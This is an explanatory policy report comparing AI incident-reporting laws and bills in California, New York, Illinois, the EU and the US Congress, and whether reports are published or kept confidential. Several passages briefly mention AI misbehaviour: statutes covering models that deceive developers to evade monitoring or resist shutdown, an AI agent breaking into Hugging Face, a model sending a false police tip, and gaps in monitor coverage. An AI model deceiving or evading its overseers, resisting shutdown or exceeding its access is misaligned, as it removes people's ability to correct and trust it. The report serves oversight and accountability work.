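# Public incident registers and confidential frontier safety reports: who gets to read about AI failures

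## What incident registers, confidential filings and public-records exemptions are

Companies, governments and private groups collect records of what goes wrong with artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some records go into a register, a website where anyone can read about each case, while others go to a government office that must keep them confidential. California chose confidentiality for the most severe events in SB 53, a law on the developers of the largest AI models that its governor signed in September 2025. People who want firms to answer publicly for their failures object to that choice, and its defenders reply that detailed accounts of failures can help future attackers.

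### Incidents and near misses

In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Organizations draw this line differently. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls a potentially harmful event that caused no harm a "hazard". The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public register, also accept near harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which compares the definitions in use. The paper also notes that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while no widely adopted system does this for AI.

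For example, an agency's software might confuse a man applying for housing support with a higher earner of the same name, so that the agency refuses his application and he falls behind on his rent. This could be an incident under the OECD's definition, which covers breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights as well as injury and damage. If a clerk had noticed the error before the refusal letter went out, it would have been a near miss.

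The man may never learn that software made the mistake, and the company that sold the software may not either. Sidhu and colleagues warn that developers can miss such diffuse harms entirely, leaving complaints from the people affected as the only signal. They cite an analysis in which humans reported 38.3% of the incidents even in commercial cloud services for generative AI, which have automated monitoring. Nobody has settled how to count such incidents. If the fault hit nine hundred applicants, a register could fairly show one incident or nine hundred.

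The other kind of case concerns frontier AI companies, and the standard example is stolen model weights. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A trained model is largely a long list of these numbers stored in files. Anyone who copies the files and has enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it. The developer cannot recall the copy, and the filters and account checks on its own servers do not apply to it.

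Under the definitions above, the theft of a model's weights is a near miss until someone does damage with the copy. California's law draws a similar line. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes unauthorized access to weights reportable as such only if death or bodily injury results.

### Registers and filings

An incident register is a published, searchable list with one entry for each incident. Outsiders compile most entries in existing AI registers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by California's governor, describes how the AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and how a machine-learning model scans news reports to fill the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. The refused housing applicant's case therefore gets an entry if he or a journalist writes about it, but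 the theft of model weights gets one only if the company or a leaker discloses it.

A frontier safety report is a filing that a frontier developer makes to a government. Frontier developers are companies that train the largest models, and several US laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations. The report may describe a "critical safety incident", the legal term for the severe events that developers must report, though its definition varies between legal texts. Or it may give the developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model used only inside the company can also pose catastrophic risk, so a developer may file a report when nothing has gone wrong and no outsider has used the system.

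None of these reporting requirements would cover the housing applicant's case. His loss is far below the threshold, and the software that rejected him may have taken a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations to build. Some of the disagreement about transparency probably arises because some people have cases like his in mind while others are thinking about stolen weights.

### What a public-records request can reach

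A report that a company files with a government office becomes a government record, so it falls under public-records laws, which let anyone request documents that a government holds. The US federal law, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), dates from 1967. States have their own laws, and a filing with a Californian office falls under the California Public Records Act. FOIA is the easiest to explain because judges have spent decades working out its details.

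Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), any person, American or not, can write to a federal agency and describe the records they want. The agency acknowledges the request, searches its files, and must generally reach a decision within 20 working days. FOIA Wiki's *FOIA Basics* explains that the agency then sends a letter stating what it will release and on what basis it withholds the rest. The act has nine exemptions that allow withholding, including those for classified national-security information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, personal privacy, and certain law-enforcement records. An agency can use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids the release. It must also try to separate out and release the harmless parts. A requester who is refused can appeal within the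 agency and then sue. Federal courts can order an agency to hand over records that it improperly withheld, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2020).

FOIA covers only what the government holds, so it doesn't cover a developer's internal log of failures until the developer sends the log to an agency. The act also doesn't require agencies to answer questions, so if no official has drawn up a list of thefts of model weights, a request for one produces nothing.

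A legislature can also exempt a whole class of documents from disclosure in advance, and most of the argument over frontier safety reports is about this kind of exemption. In federal law, such a provision works through FOIA's Exemption 3, which covers information that another federal statute protects from disclosure. According to the Department of Justice's guide to that exemption, courts have much less to examine in these cases. Judges generally ask whether the other statute qualifies as a withholding statute and whether the requested record falls within its scope. The agency does not have to show that release would do any foreseeable harm. A federal court in Pennsylvania wrote in 2008 that "it is the nature of the document, not its contents, that makes it exempt".

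Two of the guide's cases show the consequences. In 1996 a federal court in Florida let the Department of Veterans Affairs withhold mortality statistics because a statute protects the records of the department's medical quality-assurance program. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that one document, an outside party's report on how the health department was managed, fell outside the class of records protected by a similar statute for Indian health programs. Requesters can still win, but the outcome depends mainly on what kind of document they are asking for, and hardly at all on how much good or harm its release would do.

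Because the general rules already protect trade secrets, a special exemption may add little for passages that explain how thieves got past a company's security. It matters more for everything else, including the date, the company's name, the number of people hurt and what the agency did next. Without the special exemption, an agency has to justify withholding each of those details, but with it the agency only has to show that the record belongs to the exempt class.

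Officials can sometimes release exempt records. According to the Department of Justice, some statutes require officials to withhold records, while others give them some discretion.

### Four meanings of "transparency"

Commentators often use "transparency" for four separate arrangements: a duty to report to the government, a duty to publish, a right of the public to request records, and a right of officials to share what they have received. For example, the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an otherwise useful summary of SB 53, says that severe incidents are reported to the authorities and then "disclosed to the public". But the statute exempts the incident reports from public-records requests and requires the state's emergency office to produce a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated information.

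To illustrate the differences, suppose that thieves copy the weights of a developer's model and sell them to an extortion gang. The gang uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. An engineer at the developer writes a six-page report that gives the dates, the model's name, the unguarded account the thieves used to get in, and the death.

If the only rule is a duty to report, the company sends the six pages to its state's emergency office, where two or three officials read them. The hospital's regulator and other developers that may have left the same sort of account unguarded don't see the report, and the patient's family has no way to request it.

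If the company had only a duty to publish, it would post an account on its website, where the family and everyone else could read it. The company would choose the wording and would not have to send officials anything separately, so no regulator would have the original six pages to compare with the published account.

The public can have a right to request a document even when no law requires the company to report or publish anything. Suppose the company's lawyer emails the six pages to a police detective to get help. The email is now a government record. A journalist who suspects a theft can request it and may receive it with passages blacked out, especially if the investigation is still open. This access depends on the government happening to have a copy and on someone outside guessing that it does.

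Officials' right to share is the least visible of the four. Suppose a worried employee brings the six pages to the emergency office, the company has no duty to report, and the law exempts the record from public requests. The office may still be free to pass it to the health department, the legislature or the federal government. Where such provisions say officials "may" share, an official who never does so breaks no rule. Sharing with lawmakers has stronger backing in federal law. According to the Congressional Research Service, a FOIA exemption doesn't justify withholding information from Congress, although executive privilege might.

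SB 53 has separate provisions on all four, which is one reason readers can disagree about whether it is a transparency law.

### Releasing part of a record

There are several options between releasing all six pages and releasing nothing. The usual reason for wanting one is an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The engineer's description of the unguarded account is useful to other gangs as well as to other security teams.

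*Redaction* removes passages from a document before publication. In this case, it would remove the paragraph about the account and leave in the dates and the death.

*De-identification* removes the names and details that show who reported an event or was involved in it, but keeps the account of what happened. Because there are so few frontier developers, a reader might still guess the company. Sidhu and colleagues also cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data.

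*Aggregation* replaces individual reports with totals or summaries. The hospital death becomes part of a line such as "four critical safety incidents, one involving stolen weights".

*Delayed release* means publishing after a fixed period or event, such as the repair of a flaw. Bommasani and colleagues favor something like it for specific vulnerabilities, so that the people who can fix the problem hear of it first.

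### Three positions and the questions between them

Advocates of publication want a register entry for each serious incident that names the company, and would accept redaction of dangerous passages. Defenders of confidentiality want developers to send candid reports to a few officials, exempt from records requests, with only anonymized totals made public. California's legislature justified confidentiality in SB 53 on the grounds that public access to such reports might endanger people or hinder officials still responding to an incident. A middle group would keep the reports confidential but publish the lessons, such as a de-identified account of what failed and how to prevent it. Bommasani and colleagues lean toward a version of this, suggesting that agencies might share anonymized findings with other companies.

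Part of the disagreement is moral. Someone who thinks the patient's family is owed an explanation, whatever the consequences, will not change their mind because of statistics on reporting rates. But much of the rest depends on four factual questions.

1. **Do confidential reports reach people who can act on them?** If the emergency office warns other developers within days, publication has less to add. If the six pages stay in a drawer, secrecy mostly protects the company.
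2. **Does publication make firms report less?** A law can compel a filing, but the firm still decides how hard to look for trouble and how frankly to write it up.
3. **How dangerous are the details in an incident report?** The answer may differ a great deal between a wrongly refused benefit and a stolen model, and also between the paragraph on the unguarded account and the other five and a half pages.
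4. **What survives anonymization, aggregation and delay?** The middle position needs a lesson to remain useful after the company, the model and the month have gone from it. A total of four incidents a year would not tell a hospital what to fix.

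## What existing laws and bills publish and what they withhold

Suppose again that thieves copy the weights of a frontier model, a gang uses the copy to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer confirms all of this on 1 March 2027. By then California, New York and Illinois will each have a frontier AI law in force, and a developer whose model is in use in all three states will probably owe each a report. Two bills in the US House of Representatives would also require a report to the federal government. None of the five laws and bills requires anyone to publish the report. Four provide for an annual summary that officials send to politicians, but they don't expressly require officials to publish it.

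The three state laws count the same four events as critical safety incidents. The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights, including theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The third is loss of control over a model, resulting in death or bodily injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

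In the hospital case, the patient's death makes the theft reportable.

### California

SB 53's reporting rules are in section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In the hospital case, the deadline is 16 March.

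The Office has to set up a reporting channel that collects the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The statute doesn't require the developer to give the cause, the number of people hurt, or what it did afterwards. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. So the engineer's six pages could stay inside the company while the Office receives a paragraph. The reports that people argue over exempting may therefore contain little technical detail.

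A shorter deadline applies if the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, for instance because the gang is now attacking a second hospital. The developer then has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be a police force or a public safety agency. SB 53 exempts reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services from California's public-records rules, but a warning that goes straight to the police seems to fall outside that exemption and under the ordinary rules. Those rules protect police investigations, so a journalist who asked for the warning might still get little, but the police would have to justify withholding it under them.

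Members of the public can also submit reports through the Office's channel, so the hospital's head of IT could file an account of the attack. The Office must review developers' reports but "may" review those from the public. The exemption covers both kinds of report, but it doesn't stop the hospital from describing the attack to a newspaper.

The Office or the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The health department could receive the report this way. The provision does not list other developers or other hospitals as recipients, and it sets no deadline for sharing.

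Besides incident reports, the exemption from the California Public Records Act covers the summaries that large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) submit about catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The Office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The exemption also covers reports from certain employees who raise safety concerns under the law's whistleblower provisions. It has no expiry date for any of the three kinds of document.

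The exemption applies only under California's own records act. If the Office forwards the report to a federal agency, that copy becomes a federal record, and a state law doesn't count as a withholding statute under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act. The agency would have to rely on one of the act's general exemptions, such as the one for confidential commercial information, and justify withholding each passage. Officials who worry about disclosure therefore have a reason not to share reports with federal agencies, which can't have been the intention.

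The Office informs the public through an annual report, which it must produce from 1 January 2027. Each report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the Office has reviewed since the last one, but leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the Office keeps to a January schedule, the hospital death would first appear in the early 2028 report, about ten months after the developer confirmed it.

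The Office must send this annual report to the Legislature and the Governor, but section 22757.13 doesn't require the Office to publish it. For the Legislature's copy, the section refers to section 9795 of the Government Code, which deals with how agencies deliver reports to lawmakers. The public will probably still be able to read the report, because the exemption covers what people submit to the Office and not what the Office itself writes. Anyone could request a copy, and any legislator could hand one out.

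California caps its penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### New York

New York's legislature amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The earlier version allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster, and the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. It also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for "large" developers and moved enforcement to January 2027.

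In New York, the developer in the hospital case files with a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the official text of section 1422, gives the developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred or from learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has. If the company's security team had matched the gang's software to the stolen weights on 20 February, and knew about the death, the report would be due on 23 February. The company couldn't wait for its own confirmation on 1 March. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when that was.

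New York's reporting channel collects the same four items as California's and has the same rule on imminent danger. New York also exempts the reports from its public-records law, article six of the Public Officers Law. Unlike California, it extends the exemption to copies that the office sends to other governmental entities, so a journalist can't get the hospital report by asking the state health department for its copy. Federal law would still govern a federal agency's copy. The wider exemption may make New York's officials more willing to share reports. The office also has more permitted recipients than its California counterpart, since it can send reports to other governmental entities generally, at its discretion. It must consider sending them to the state's attorney general.

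Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. New York's office can forward these summaries to other government bodies. California's sharing provision lists incident reports and employee reports but not the summaries, so it's less clear that officials there may forward them.

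The first annual report is due in 2028. Like California's, it must contain anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. New York's must also include recommended changes to the law, other relevant developments, and any information the office "deems relevant to frontier model safety". That last phrase would let the office describe how the hospital attack unfolded, within the same limits on trade secrets and security, but nobody can force it to. The report goes to nine people: the governor, four legislative leaders, and the chairs and ranking members of two technology committees. As in California, the law does not require the office to publish it.

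The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, which may cover "post-critical safety incident information". The exemption from records requests wouldn't stop the office from making a developer publish its own account once an incident was over. The office probably couldn't impose a full incident register this way, but of the three states, New York gives its regulator the most room to add publication requirements without a new statute.

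### Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

The developer again has 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires it to send the report to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who can sue the company. The enforcer in Illinois therefore receives the hospital report at the same time as the emergency planners, while in New York the enforcer receives it only if the office decides to forward it.

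Sharing beyond those two follows California's wording, including the duty to "strongly consider" the risks. The exemption from the state's Freedom of Information Act is broader than in the other states. It covers incident reports, internal-use risk assessments, unredacted audit reports, and auditors' notes and working papers that officials obtain. It also covers "any covered employee report made under Section 30", which looks like a drafting slip, because section 30 deals with the act's relationship to other laws and the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A requester could try to exploit the mismatch, though a court might well read the clause as the legislature evidently meant it.

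Illinois has the longest wait for a summary. The agency's first annual report is due by 1 January 2029, two years after the law takes effect, so an incident in January 2027 could go unmentioned in any official Illinois publication until then. The report goes to the General Assembly and the Governor, and its contents match New York's list.

The New York and Illinois laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their penalties for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers. A company that trained a model above the computing threshold and earned $400 million last year would have to report the hospital incident but would face no civil penalty under these provisions if it didn't. Both laws also rule out private lawsuits over violations, so the patient's family couldn't sue over a missing report, though they could still sue over the death under ordinary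 law.

### When a federal rule replaces the state report

All three states can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to their own or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal requirements instead, even if they don't require it to report anything to the state.

New York still requires a developer that takes this route to send the state's office every critical safety incident report at the same time as it sends it to the federal authorities. California's and Illinois's provisions do not. If Californian officials designated a federal rule, the hospital report might go only to the federal authorities, and federal law would govern access to it. It might also be left out of California's annual total, because that total covers incidents the state's Office has reviewed.

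### The European Union

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, places a duty of confidentiality on everyone who applies the act, from the European Commission to national market surveillance authorities, rather than listing exempt documents. It directs them to protect certain interests in particular, including trade secrets, the conduct of inspections and investigations, and public and national security. Authorities must also request only the data they strictly need and delete it when they no longer need it.

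The duty doesn't stop authorities from exchanging information with each other or issuing warnings. A national authority that received the hospital report could therefore alert its counterparts in other member states and warn other hospitals. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A Californian office could read a European report if such an arrangement existed.

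Nothing in the act requires authorities to publish incident reports. The closest thing to a duty to inform the public is in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which the act extends to AI systems. It requires national authorities to publish any information they consider relevant to protecting end users, so the patient's family would be relying on the authorities' judgment here too.

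### The FRONTIER Act

Two bills in the US House of Representatives, neither of which is law, would create federal reporting duties and protect the reports in very different ways.

The first is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, led by the California Republican Jay Obernolte. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action as of early September.

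The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the states' condition that someone must be hurt. The bill classifies any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control over the model, as a critical safety incident. A developer would have to report stolen weights even if the thieves never harmed anyone with them.

The developer would file an incident report with a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, within 72 hours of having reason to believe an incident had occurred. The report's contents would resemble the states' list, but the Under Secretary could require more by regulation. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to report it to law enforcement within 24 hours. The filing channel would be confidential, and only staff with a specific need to know could access it.

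State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and those who did could sue developers for violations. Many more officials would receive the hospital report than under any current state law. Copies would also be subject to the public-records laws of every state that opted in, and the bill has no clause exempting those copies.

The bill doesn't exempt the federal copy from the Freedom of Information Act either. Its only exemption is in section 5, which deals with independent organizations that would assess the very largest developers, and it covers assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives "pursuant to this section". Incident reports are filed under section 4. The bill promises a confidential filing channel, but that isn't a statutory exemption, so the Department of Commerce would have to justify any refusal to release a report under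 the Act's general rules. The exemption for confidential commercial information would probably cover much of the hospital report, but it would be harder to apply to the date of the attack or the fact that a patient died.

This may be an oversight, since the drafters clearly wanted these reports to stay confidential. But the bill would create the most open of the five regimes if Congress passed it unamended.

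Section 9 of the bill would make the consequences larger by stopping states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the laws it targets. Without those reporting duties, the public's access to a report would depend on federal law and on the records laws of the states whose attorneys general had opted in.

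By 1 January 2028 and every year after that, the Under Secretary would have to send Congress and the President a report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. The report could not include anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground for withholding that the states don't have. In the hospital case, an official who applied that last ground strictly could remove the fact that the account was unguarded, which is the one thing another developer would want to know.

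### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The second bill is H.R. 9477, the AI Incident Reporting Act, sponsored by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Its June 2026 text would require far more detail from developers than any of the other texts and would protect the filing far more thoroughly.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce decide by regulation which models and developers to cover, instead of using the 10^26 threshold. A covered developer would have seven days to report any of a long list of events, including theft of model weights, attempted thefts that had a credible prospect of success, and a model trying to evade oversight or resist shutdown. The list also covers capabilities, so a developer would have to report that a model had become able to materially speed up serious cyberattacks or the making of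 biological weapons.

The list also includes near misses. A developer must report when serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to its own safeguards, prevented it. If the thieves had obtained the weights but lacked the hardware to run them, that case would qualify, because the bill's examples of such factors include "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user".

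The developer would have to report what it knew about the suspected attacker, the method of attack, the vulnerability, the safeguard that failed, and any implications for national security or public safety. It would also have to supplement the report as it learned more. The report would be much closer to the engineer's six pages than to California's short statement.

In exchange, the bill offers three protections. It would exempt the information from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and specifically cites Exemption 3, which any federal statute enacted since 2009 must do to qualify under that exemption. (The FRONTIER Act's exemption cites FOIA as a whole, and a court might have to decide whether that is enough.) The bill would also exempt the information from state and local records laws, and both exemptions would still apply when the Secretary shared a report with another agency.

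Finally, nobody could obtain the report through pretrial discovery or use it as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. The same protection would cover material the developer created solely to prepare the report. No government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

Exceptions would let agencies use the information to respond to or prevent a danger, and let the Secretary use it to enforce the reporting duty. A company would also remain liable for the incident itself if the other side could prove its case with independently obtained information.

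The patient's family could therefore sue. They could demand the company's server logs, which it keeps for other reasons, but not the six pages if the engineer wrote them only for the filing. The family couldn't read the filing, so they might not know which logs to ask for. A prosecutor who had read it would have to show that the case rested on other evidence.

Outside the executive branch, only ten members of Congress would have a right to hear about the filing: the Speaker, the Senate majority leader, the minority leaders of both chambers, and six committee chairs. The Secretary would have to inform them within 48 hours if a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days for supplemental reports. Read literally, the clause doesn't cover a first report that describes no such risk, though the drafters may have meant it to. The list includes no ranking committee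 members, so the minority party would hear only through its two leaders.

The bill does not provide for an annual summary, even an anonymized one. The public would get no information under it unless an official or a politician chose to speak.

### The US texts side by side

The table sets out what each text would mean for the hospital report. The penalties are the maximum for failing to file.

| Law or bill | Who receives the report | Deadline | Public-records requests | Annual summary | Maximum penalty |
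|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Exempt | From 1 January 2027, to Legislature and Governor | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Exempt, including copies sent to other government bodies | From 1 January 2028, to governor and eight legislators | $1 million, then $3 million; large developers only |
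| Illinois, SB 315 (in force 2027) | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Exempt | By 1 January 2029, to General Assembly and Governor | $1 million, then $3 million; large developers only |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general who opt in | 72 hours | No specific exemption for incident reports | By 1 January 2028, to Congress and President | $1 million per violation per day |
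| H.R. 9477, AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | Exempt under federal, state and local law | None; notice to ten members of Congress | $2 million per violation per day |

The first four texts also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. H.R. 9477 leaves it to the Secretary to set a faster schedule for such cases.

### What developers must publish themselves

The laws that keep incident reports confidential also require developers to publish a good deal about safety. New York's legislators wrote in the opening findings of their bill that standardized disclosures by developers are meant to inform "the government and the public", while incident reporting lets the authorities learn of risks promptly.

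Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework on their websites, describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. This includes how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to deploy, protect unreleased weights, and identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic information such as its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. According to Morrison Foerster, the California and New York requirements are identical. Illinois's are very similar, but its framework requirement starts only in 2028.

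Neither document has to mention actual incidents. The family could read in the framework how the company says it responds to stolen weights but find nothing about the theft that led to the death.

The public might still find a trace of a theft of model weights. When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the company rewrote its rules on access to weights after the theft, it would have to give a public reason. It could say vaguely that it was strengthening access controls. But the laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that attributed the change to a routine review could get into trouble, although somebody would first have to know about the theft.

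Developers may black out parts of what they publish. New York and Illinois allow redactions to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The developer initially decides what to remove, and neither law gives readers a procedure for challenging the choice.

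Officials must respect nearly the same grounds in their annual summaries and weigh them before sharing incident reports. Legislators treated these grounds as reasons to remove particular passages from a framework and explain why, but they exempted incident reports in full, including passages that touch on none of the grounds.

Illinois goes further than the other two states with its audits. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to check whether it has complied with the act's publication and framework rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The report has to describe material deviations and the reasons for them. Developers must follow their own frameworks, which cover the security of weights, so an auditor who found that the stolen account involved a breach of the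 company's own rules would have to report it. The public might then learn more about the hospital case from the published copy than from the state's annual summary. The auditor doesn't check whether the company filed its incident reports, though, because that duty is in a different section of the act.

Officials in Illinois may not see much more of the audit than the public does. The developer sends the agency and the Attorney General a redacted version, and the redactions still apply when they ask for access to the report. There is an exemption for unredacted audit reports, but the act gives officials no clear right to demand them.

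The FRONTIER Act would be stricter on this point. It has similar publication duties and yearly audits, but a developer that redacted a publication would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, it adds assessments by a licensed independent organization at least every six months, with a redacted version on the developer's website. The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review of any redaction in these assessments they thought too broad. The Under Secretary would then have to decide within 30 days, reading the full text if necessary. There is no equivalent review for incident reports because they have no public version.

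The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Any such order would have to identify the developer and the model and describe, "with reasonable particularity", the circumstances that created the danger. The Secretary would have to publish every final order, with redactions on the usual grounds. A provisional order, which would lapse within 45 days, would go to congressional committees within three days but wouldn't have to be published.

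## The case for publishing incident reports

California nearly required developers to publish more than they do now. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The committee also wanted the Attorney General to publish an annual summary of incidents. By September legislators had replaced these with the law's current requirements, which are confidential summaries of the assessments and a report to politicians.

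In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the change to the risk assessments among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Another change on the list narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, which in July included any theft of a covered model's weights but by September included only thefts that led to death or injury. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended.

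The advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53 (Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) remained its sponsors after these changes, so they should not be counted as opponents of confidentiality. Complaints about secrecy are easier to find in journalism. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, wrote in December 2025 that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility" and that the state's anonymized report won't tell the public which models pose a threat. It also cited broader criticism of the law from unnamed critics. In New York, the State Senate press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* announced that the RAISE Act "expands access to critical safety incident reports". That is true for officials, who can share reports more widely than officials in California can. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies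 Report Disasters* (2026), an article on a small news site, covers the same reports under the heading "What the public does not get".

Researchers who want AI incident registers mostly make a somewhat different complaint, that companies and governments record too few incidents. They often only imply their objection to exemptions.

### Four arguments for publication

One argument for publishing incident reports is that they help people harmed by AI systems seek redress. People can claim compensation, or get a decision reversed, only if they know that an AI system was at fault and who ran it. Often only people inside the responsible company or agency know this. If they record the failure in a confidential file, the person it harmed still can't act on it.

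Two incidents in 2026 showed how much victims can depend on AI companies to tell them what happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticized the delay. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts how an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were behind it.

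The redress argument best fits the man whose housing application failed because of a software error. Unlike a police department or a technology company, he has no investigators. But opening SB 53's files wouldn't help him, because the law doesn't cover his case. He would need a wider reporting duty, such as the one the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed for the UK government's own use of AI. In the think tank's paper, *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane gives wrongly revoked benefits as an example of what the government should report and says officials could "possibly" share the reports with the public. Even then, an entry would have to name the agency, the software and the period, or the man might not recognize his own case.

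Advocates also argue that independent researchers find patterns that firms and agencies miss. A company sees only its own systems, and an agency sees only what companies send it. Researchers who can read everyone's reports can compare companies and check one account against another, so publication should uncover problems that would otherwise continue. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) made a general version of this argument to California's working group on frontier AI, saying that transparency lets researchers study AI's impacts rigorously. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues add in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks may become apparent only after a model is in use.

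There is decent evidence that companies miss many incidents. In *Deviant Machines*, a study of autonomous misbehavior by AI agents, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) point out that the company operating an agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing of disclosure. OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of the samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases. Anthropic's first scan of its own records missed one of four incidents. Transluce, an independent laboratory, then used public traces of agent activity to move the earliest known case from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

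Transluce did this without any confidential filings, though. Its work shows that outsiders can find what companies overlook, but not that they need the companies' reports to do it. The reports would probably still help, since Transluce's cases can be identified as early only because companies had already disclosed some of theirs.

A reporting rule needs some penalty behind it, and publishing the reports would add one that doesn't depend on the regulator. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest developer that the law counts as large. The state also has few ways to discover violations. After legislators cut independent audits from SB 53, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described enforcement as more "trust" than "verify", because catching a company would depend almost entirely on an insider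 speaking up. Customers, investors and journalists can punish a company without any of the state's powers, but only if they know what it did.

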